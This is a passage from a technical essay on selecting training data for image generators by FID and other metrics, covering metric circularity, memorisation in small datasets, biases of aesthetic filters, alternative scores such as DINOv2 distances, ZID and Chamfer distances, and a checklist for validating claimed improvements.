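The Inception network both chose the images and computed the scores, and keeping the original reference set doesn't remove that circularity. Another reviewer of DeVries and colleagues raised this objection and observed that the advantage on FID and IS was noticeably smaller, though still present, with VGG, an older image classifier. The researchers agreed and added a note to the paper. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later suspected a similar problem with FID but didn't test for it.

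In a partial test in the original paper, DeVries and colleagues trained SAGAN on several halves of ImageNet, each selected using the Gaussian score with a different network. They always computed IS and FID with Inception. The last column shows each alternative's FID improvement as a share of the improvement from the Inception filter.

| Network used for filtering | What it learned from | IS | FID | Share of improvement |
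|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 15.4 | 21.4 | – |
| Inception, untrained | Nothing | 15.5 | 21.9 | None |
| ResNet-50 (SwAV) | Images without class labels | 20.3 | 16.7 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs of places | 20.6 | 16.5 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 22.0 | 14.6 | 77% |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram images | 24.1 | 14.1 | 83% |
| Inception | ImageNet classes | 25.7 | 12.6 | 100% |

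Even a network trained without class labels produced just over half of the improvement, so sharing a network can't explain most of the result. The gap of 2.0 between Inception and the ResNet-50 trained on the same classes may better indicate how much sharing helps. Those two filters gave almost the same precision (0.77 and 0.76) and the same recall (0.59). But Inception could be a better filter, which would explain part of the gap.

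An important limitation of the test is that the researchers never scored the filtered generators with a different network. The closest they came to an independent check was the Classification Accuracy Score, which a reviewer had requested. They trained a new classifier only on BigGAN's images and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 9.21% when trained on images from the unfiltered GAN and 8.42% when trained on images from the filtered one. An earlier test with a smaller classifier had shown a larger drop, from 8.69% to 6.31%. By this measure, filtering made the generated images slightly less useful. They may not have looked worse, because classifiers generally benefit more from varied training images than from realistic ones.

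### The reviewers' wider objections

Reviewers of the paper by DeVries and colleagues mostly accepted the experiments but disagreed about what the results meant. One called the method perhaps the most effective way yet of reducing training time, but argued that researchers should build models that can learn outliers rather than delete outliers from the data. Another objected that a GAN can never learn what the filter removes. Truncation also gives up variety for realism, but only after training, so a user can turn it off and get the variety back.

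A third reviewer concluded that "our evaluation metrics remain broken". Deleting the more diverse half of the data had improved nearly every score, including several that are supposed to measure diversity. The reviewer suggested that either the scores don't measure diversity at all, or generators were still so poor that better realism could outweigh any loss of diversity.

The researchers favoured the explanation based on poor generators, and their results mostly support it. FID and coverage eventually got worse as the filter removed more images, so both respond to variety. But FID kept improving until 60% of the images were gone, which shows that a score can measure variety and still give it too little weight to stop someone from deleting most of a dataset.

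If poor realism explains the gains, filtering should help less when a dataset is easier to learn. A reviewer predicted this for aligned face photographs, which people have already cropped and selected, and the researchers' results on celebrity faces supported the prediction. Filtering raised precision from 0.83 to 0.85, but recall fell from 0.41 to 0.35 and FID worsened from 11.92 to 13.25.

### How deleting rare images and deleting common ones can both help

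Instance selection could improve FID by deleting rare images, and data cleansing by deleting common ones, because the generators were making different errors.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A weak generator produces malformed versions of the unusual images, with even more extreme features, so its standard deviation is 3 and its distance from the real images is $(3-2)^2 = 1$. Deleting unusual training images might lower the generator's standard deviation to 1.8 and the distance to 0.04.

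A stronger generator makes well-formed images but too many of the common kinds. Its standard deviation is 1.4, which gives a distance of 0.36. Deleting common training images might raise the standard deviation to 1.8 and again reduce the distance to 0.04. Deleting unusual images might instead lower it to 1 and increase the distance to 1.

SAGAN on ImageNet probably resembles the weak generator in this example, since it had to learn 1,000 varied classes with limited capacity. The digit generator resembles the stronger one. When Terashita and colleagues used an anomaly detector to delete unusual digits, FID worsened at every deletion rate.

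Neither method shows that rare or common images are bad in themselves. Instance selection ranks images without using a generator, so the ranking is the same whether a GAN renders unusual images badly or makes too few of them. A researcher could check what the generator gets wrong before using instance selection. If the generator draws foxes from behind well but too rarely, deleting such photographs from the training data will make the problem worse.

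### Copying from a small training set

Deleting too many images may also lead the generator to reproduce the ones that remain. A copy of a photograph is as realistic as the original, so copying can improve FID even though the generator has not learned to make new images.

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured this effect in October. They trained diffusion models on random subsets of several datasets, with sizes ranging from ten images to the full set. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest, measured in pixels. These were the results for their largest model on CIFAR-10:

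| Training images | Share of copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 710 | 60.7% | 30.6 |
| 2,900 | 0.1% | 89.2 |
| 6,500 | – | 23.1 |
| 50,000 | 0% | 7.8 |

Choosing between the two smallest training sets by FID would favor the one with 710 images, even though most of the output from the model trained on it was copied. The model trained on 2,900 images produced almost no copies, but its new images were blurred. Its worse FID correctly reflected their lower realism, but FID doesn't measure whether images are new, so the score didn't reveal the copying among the sharper images.

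Using fresh photographs as the reference set wouldn't solve this. The 710 training images could make up at most 1.4% of the 50,000 reference images, so any overlap can't have improved the model's score much. Chen's figures for sampling error suggest that 710 real CIFAR-10 photographs would have an FID of roughly 35, close to the model's 30.6. The model's score was therefore about what a generator would get by only copying its training images.

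The training set size at which copying becomes a risk depends on the dataset and the size of the model. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, Pai and colleagues' largest model, with 83 million parameters, copied 17% of the time with 400 training images and 0.4% of the time with 1,000. Their smallest, with 6.7 million parameters, almost never copied with 400. Even the strictest filter in the SAGAN experiment left about 128,000 images, so large-scale copying seems unlikely there. Copying is a more realistic concern for someone who starts with a few thousand photographs and deletes most of them. GANs may also have different thresholds, since their generators learn from training images only through the discriminator.

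Stein and colleagues found that three published scores for detecting copies of training images were unreliable on real generators. They first searched 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators for near-identical training images. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had copied some, but they found no conclusive cases of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. None of the three scores dependably identified the CIFAR-10 generators that copied most, although all three had responded correctly in an artificial test where images became steadily closer copies.

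To find out why, Stein and colleagues recalculated the two scores that allowed it, AuthPct and $C_T$, replacing the training set with test images that the generators had never seen and so couldn't have copied. The results hardly changed, so these scores must mainly measure something other than copying. They suspect that AuthPct mostly reflects realism and $C_T$ mostly reflects whether a generator covers too little of the data. They recommend searching directly for copies by comparing each generated image's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to other nearby training images. This takes more work and needs tuning, but it produces pairs of images that a person can check.

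### Filtering by learned quality scores

Developers of recent image generators often filter training data with a model that predicts how good an image is. In the system described in *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model rates each image for aesthetics, technical quality, richness of structure and agreement with its caption. The system discards images whose required text is missing or illegible, then those that match their captions poorly. It keeps the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score.

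These filters don't target FID, but they have a similar weakness, because they remove images that the scoring model rates too low. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that helped select the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Developers often use a threshold of 6.5, but many kinds of art failed to reach even 6.

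| Kind of art | Images | Share scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (WikiArt) | 4,602 | 47% |
| European paintings (museum) | 2,289 | 21% |
| Abstract paintings (WikiArt) | 4,968 | 0% |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (museum) | 6,191 | 0% |

The predictor may partly favour flat pictures over photographs of objects, which would lower the scores of many museum collections, but that doesn't explain the result for abstract paintings. In a separate analysis of about 1.2 billion web images, Taylor and colleagues found that images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, while images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The audit measured what filtering removes from a dataset, but didn't retrain a generator to see what it could no longer make.

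*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two otherwise identical text-to-image diffusion models, one trained on about 1.18 billion images and the other on the 43% that passed an additional filter. Most of the filter's rules were simple limits on properties such as size, brightness, colour saturation and watermarks, and it also required a minimum "natural score". The table shows the results after 1.6 million training steps.

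| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench (following long prompts) | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval (objects and their attributes) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG (overall) | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| OneIG (rendering text) | 0.524 | 0.118 |
| FDr6 (lower is better) | 2.41 | 3.22 |

The model trained on filtered images lost most of its ability to render text. The report doesn't identify the rule responsible, but the filter may have rejected posters and screenshots because they often have large plain areas or very bright backgrounds. Someone who checked only DPG-Bench would have seen no decline.

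FDr6, the average Fréchet distance over six feature spaces, was worse for the filtered model at all 32 checkpoints. The team cautions that this comparison may be unfair because the training sets differed. If the reference images resemble the unfiltered data, the unfiltered model has an advantage. That advantage is appropriate if the goal is to reproduce the variety of the original images, but less so if some of those images were unwanted. The drop in text rendering is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a reference set. However, the team trained only one model of each kind.

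Filtering can also help. *LACON* (2026) reports that plain training gave better results with filtered data than with unfiltered data. But *Alchemist* (2025), which describes a dataset for refining text-to-image models, found that very strict limits on predicted quality skewed the dataset's content, and the resulting models followed prompts less well.

Some developers keep the low-quality images but change how the model uses them. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) ranks ImageNet's images with CLIP-IQA, a quality score based on CLIP, and uses the lowest 90% mainly at the noisier stages of diffusion training. It reports better quality as measured by CLIP, but using CLIP to both sort the images and score the results raises the same concern as using Inception for both. *LACON* gives the model each image's quality scores during training, so that a user can request high quality later. The MOSS-Image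 team chose to mention flaws such as watermarks and blur in the captions instead of deleting the images. A GAN that accepts labels could use the same idea, although these papers tested it only on diffusion models.

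## Other scores and checks for choosing data

A score that ranks finished generators better than FID does can still be a poor guide to choosing training data, because choosing data to improve the score may find weaknesses in it that ordinary models never expose. The estimators that Terashita and colleagues use to find harmful images work only if the score changes smoothly with the pixels, but that smoothness also makes the score easier to exploit.

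### Fréchet distances in other feature spaces

The simplest alternative is to keep FID's formula but replace the Inception network with DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, or CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. In Stein and colleagues' human study, the DINOv2 distance agreed with people's judgments far better than FID did on ImageNet and bedrooms, though not on faces.

These distances are also harder to improve by accident. Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023), in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, selected generated images to suit the Inception network's ImageNet classes. This improved FID by about 50% but the DINOv2 distance by only about 2%.

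A distance in DINOv2 or CLIP features is as smooth as FID, so an optimiser can target it directly. Yang and colleagues trained copies of the one-step generator pMF-B, each to lower the Fréchet distance in a different network's feature space, then measured the distances in the other spaces. The table shows how much each distance changed. No copy was trained to lower the CLIP distance, so the last column is an independent check on all of them.

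| Trained on | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | −76% | −26% | −38% | −16% | −10% |
| ConvNeXt | −51% | −51% | −46% | −44% | −16% |
| DINOv2 | +47% | −79% | −21% | −45% | −32% |
| MAE | +93% | −48% | −92% | −53% | −43% |
| SigLIP | +132% | −58% | −34% | −88% | −53% |

Targeting DINOv2 lowered the CLIP distance about three times as much as targeting Inception did. Targeting SigLIP lowered it even more, but SigLIP was also trained with captions, so CLIP is a less independent check on that result. For every network, the targeted distance fell by more than the CLIP distance, so it overstated the gain. The increases in the Inception column came with better object structure in the images, so a worse FID doesn't prove that a change did harm.

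*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method, fine-tuning a generator using a discriminator that worked on one network's features. With Inception features, the DINOv2 distance fell only from 159 to 151. It fell to 87 with SigLIP features and to 58 with DINOv2's own features.

Changing the network doesn't fix the formula, which still compares only the means and covariances of the features. Chen used DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, to extract features from real CIFAR-10 photographs and fitted a Gaussian to them. Random vectors drawn from that Gaussian were closer to the photographs' features (a distance of 33.9) than the features of other real photographs were (76.5). *GPIC* (2026) reports that DINOv2 distances also depend on the size of the model and on whether it includes registers, extra inputs that suppress artefacts in its features.

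DINOv2 may also be unreliable for subjects missing from its training data. On photographs of crops, Projected FastGAN had a better DINOv2 distance than a diffusion-based GAN, although Veeramacheneni and colleagues considered the diffusion-based GAN better. They suspect that DINOv2 was not trained on farm images. Their Fréchet Wavelet Distance needs no trained network. It splits each image into frequency bands, computes a Fréchet distance for each band and averages the results. The diffusion-based GAN scored only slightly better on it, 1.36 against 1.44 (lower is better). The distance did not change when they selected images to improve FID.

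This independence makes the wavelet distance a useful check, but it would be a poor target. The wavelet transform is linear, so the score depends only on the mean and covariance of the pixels. Random cloudy patterns with the same pixel mean and covariance as the photographs would score close to zero.

### ZID

In August 2026, Chen proposed ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) to detect differences that FID misses. ZID pools the real and generated images and measures how similar each pair is in feature space. It adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones, then compares both totals with what they would be if the labels "real" and "generated" were shuffled.

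If a generator makes every fox too red, the total similarity within each set is high for both real and generated foxes, because images in each set resemble one another more than they resemble images in the other set. If the generated foxes are too alike, their total is high but the total for real foxes is low. Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* that in many dimensions, the less varied set forms an inner layer and the more varied set forms a sparse shell around it. Images in the shell are often closer to the inner layer than to one another. The high and low totals can cancel out in a score that adds them, as KID effectively does.

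ZID therefore keeps both a weighted sum of the totals and their difference. It does this for three measures of similarity, one based on ranks and two on smooth functions of distance, which gives six components. The program scales each component so that shuffled labels would give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It converts each value to the probability $r$ of a normal variable lying at least that far from zero, sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, and computes

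$$S = -\ln \min_i \frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}$$

with the minimum capped at 1. If one component is 4 and the rest are near zero, the score is about 7.9. If all six are 4, it is about 9.7. A strong signal in one component is therefore enough to raise the score.

In Chen's tests with small samples, ZID detected the loss of half the classes 80% of the time, compared with 94% for FID. It detected a 5% reduction in all variation 89% of the time, compared with 8% for FID. ZID also detected each of eight other kinds of change at least 70% of the time, while each of the twelve outside methods detected at least one of them 8% of the time or less.

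ZID can also show whether generated images are too uniform or too spread out, which would help someone decide whether to delete unusual photographs. For the diffusion model DiT, ZID showed too much spread at the loosest guidance setting and too little at stricter ones. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, however, ZID's components gave conflicting results at two of the three settings, so it did not show whether those images were too uniform or too spread out.

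ZID's rank-based components change in jumps, so gradient methods can't use the whole score directly, although they could use its four smooth components. Chen had optimised noise images to get a good FID, and ZID detected them, scoring them 17.2 against 0.86 for real photographs. This test doesn't show whether ZID would stay reliable if images were optimised for ZID itself. When ZID uses Inception features, it would probably give a good score to noise images that each matched a real photograph's features, like those made by Alfarra and colleagues.

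### Chamfer distances

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) proposed two scores in November that measure fidelity and diversity separately. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both.

These scores avoid the worst failures of precision and recall. In the earlier example, the scattered values −100, −50, 50 and 100 got perfect recall for the real values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their Chamfer-Coverage is 48.5 and their Chamfer-Fidelity is 73.5, which reflect how far apart the two sets are. Vashist and his co-authors also damaged 5,000 photographs by adding noise to compressed versions of them. As the noise increased, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 while Chamfer-Fidelity worsened from 31.4 to 35.0.

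The Chamfer scores can also differ widely between generators with similar FIDs. StyleGAN-XL and DiT had FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their Chamfer-Fidelity scores were 76.2 and 58.0. Human judgments matched that gap, as StyleGAN-XL fooled people about half as often as DiT did in the study by Stein and colleagues. For JiT-H, training on Inception features improved FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but worsened both Chamfer scores. As with JiT-B, the retrained model had to make each image in one step, which is harder.

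Vashist's team computed these Chamfer scores with DINOv2 features, and the ordinary DINOv2 Fréchet distance also ranked DiT above StyleGAN-XL and the original JiT-H above the retrained one. Much of the Chamfer scores' advantage over FID may therefore come from using DINOv2. But the Fréchet distance ranked Priming-L, a one-step generator, above DiT, while both Chamfer scores ranked it below. Without human ratings of Priming-L, it isn't clear which ranking was right.

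Unlike precision and recall, the Chamfer scores have no jumps. The distance to the nearest image changes gradually, even when a different image becomes the nearest. An influence estimator could therefore target them, but they would have serious weaknesses:

- A generator that copies the reference photographs gets a perfect Chamfer-Fidelity of zero.
- Chamfer-Fidelity improves if a generator makes only typical images, since these tend to have close neighbours.
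- Chamfer-Coverage hardly responds to proportions. When 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes grew from 10% to 90% of a set of real photographs, it worsened only from 10.09 to 11.14, while FID went from 0.76 to 26.64.

The weak response to proportions matters because data cleansing seemed to help mainly by correcting those proportions. Vashist and colleagues scored generators trained on Fréchet distances, but they didn't train one on Chamfer distances or test for copying.

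The scores look more promising as a check. Each score is an average over images, so a researcher can look up the values for individual photographs. For example, after deleting photographs of foxes seen from behind from the training data, the researcher could measure whether held-out photographs of such foxes were now further from the nearest generated image.

### How fidelity and diversity metrics did on basic tests

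Researchers have often found a fault in one metric and proposed another to fix it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced density and coverage because precision and recall failed to detect when two distributions were identical and were not robust to outliers. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, compiled a set of tests from the known failures, ran the tests on six pairs of metrics, and concluded that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed.

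The tests use artificial data for which the metrics' correct behaviour is known. Some move one Gaussian away from another, change its spread or add an outlier. Others remove clusters, invent new ones, or replace two clusters with one wide one. Further tests vary the sample size or compare a sphere with a ring-shaped surface around it. Each metric had 30 criteria to meet. Fourteen tested whether it broadly behaved as intended, 13 tested whether it came close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, and three concerned sample size and the scale of the data. The table gives the number of criteria each metric passed.

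| Metrics | Fidelity: intended behaviour (of 14) | Fidelity: all (of 30) | Diversity: intended behaviour (of 14) | Diversity: all (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 8 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4 | 10 | 4 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
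| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 | 13 | 7 | 10 |

Failing to reach 0 or 1 matters less for choosing data, because that involves comparing two versions of a generator. But even on intended behaviour, no metric passed more than 9 of the 14 criteria. All six diversity metrics failed when one wide cluster replaced two separate ones. All 12 metrics failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Deleting one kind of photograph might well produce such a narrow change.

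Density passed the most criteria overall, but maximising it could still drive a generator away from the real data. Its ideal value is about 1, and in some high-dimensional tests it reached about 200 for distributions that did not match.

The totals give only a rough ranking, because they count every criterion equally and two of the tests mainly concern tabular data rather than images. Räisä and colleagues did not test FID or the Inception score. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful if its users know which failures apply to their data.

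### Targets other than image scores

If generated images are meant to train a classifier, a researcher can train one on them and measure its accuracy on real photographs. This target usually rewards variety more than FID does. When DeVries and colleagues filtered ImageNet, FID improved but this accuracy fell. According to *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), stronger guidance can make images more photorealistic but less diverse. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) used weaker guidance in Stable Diffusion to make more varied training images for classifiers, though the images looked slightly worse.

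Comparing two training sets this way requires using the same guidance setting and number of generated images for both. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) describes the guidance setting as crucial and reports that generating more images was sometimes enough to beat training on real data alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every comparison needs a new classifier. A classifier can reach high accuracy even when the generated images it was trained on don't look real to people.

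Another check is to use a classifier to tell generated images from real ones. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), classifiers recognised 96.2% of a diffusion model's images as fake. When a classifier of this kind guided the generator, the share fell to 79.9%. The paper treats this drop as greater realism, but images that are harder for a classifier to detect do not necessarily look more realistic to people.

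Human ratings measure realism directly, but detecting a small difference can take hundreds of participants, and people who see one image at a time can't judge variety. A model that predicts ratings would be inexpensive and smooth, but it would be another imperfect score. Yang and colleagues note that over-optimising a language model against a model of people's preferences can produce output that people actually like less.

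Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to its training images, and for diffusion models it often uses the training loss. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to real images, and its loss is the average error in doing so. When measured on held-out photographs, this loss is smooth, needs no other network and counts unusual photographs as well as common ones. A model that had only memorised its training images would probably do badly on held-out photographs.

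However, Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of training works on individual noisy images and never directly compares the generated distribution with the real one. Removing some photographs could therefore lower the loss without improving the generated images. The loss also can't be used for GANs, whose generators don't learn by removing noise from real images.

### Testing a claim that selection improved a generator

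None of these scores is safe enough to be the only target. A claim that choosing training data improved a generator is much more convincing if it survives the following checks:

1. **Use new photographs for the final score.** Choose deletions with validation photographs and evaluate the result on test photographs. Draw both from the original data, so that deletion doesn't change the standard.
2. **Measure the result in an unrelated feature space.** A gain in FID may come from details that only the Inception network registers. If the researcher selected images with Inception features, a distance in DINOv2 features is a better check than KID or precision in the same features.
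3. **Delete the same number of images at random.** Smaller training sets can change how a GAN learns, so an improvement over the full dataset may have nothing to do with which images the researcher deleted.
4. **Repeat everything with new seeds.** The ranking of images can change between runs, so the selection needs repeating as well as the retraining.
5. **Report diversity and copying.** Deletion can make images more realistic by removing difficult subjects or leaving few enough photographs to memorise. A search for near-copies should show pairs that people can inspect.
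6. **Ask people to compare the images.** Hide which generator made each set and randomise their positions, as Yang and his co-authors did. Ask about variety as well as fidelity, and include the kinds of image that the researcher deleted.

Checking the distance in another feature space isn't enough to tell whether a lower FID means better images. Reweighting generated faces and training pMF-B on Inception features both lowered FID a great deal and the CLIP distance only a little, but only the pMF-B images looked clearly better. This is why human comparison of the images matters.

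The cat experiment by Terashita and colleagues passes the first check because they used separate validation and test photographs. It also includes random deletion, which could account for most of the gain in density but not for the gain in coverage.

The other checks are incomplete. FID, density and coverage all used Inception features, and Kynkäänniemi's team was able to lower FID for cats far more than the CLIP distance. Terashita's team ran the experiment once and collected no human ratings. They measured diversity, but density and coverage can't reveal copying. Copying was a risk because the strictest deletion rate left only about 330 photographs, although training only a small set of added weights probably limited how much the generator could memorise.

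The experiment supports the claim that selection improved FID on unseen photographs in one run, probably by making rarer cats more common, but it doesn't yet show that the method makes better generators. If the trained models still exist, their images could be scored with DINOv2 and searched for copies without retraining. Those checks should come before repeating the experiment and recruiting people to judge the cats, which would cost more.
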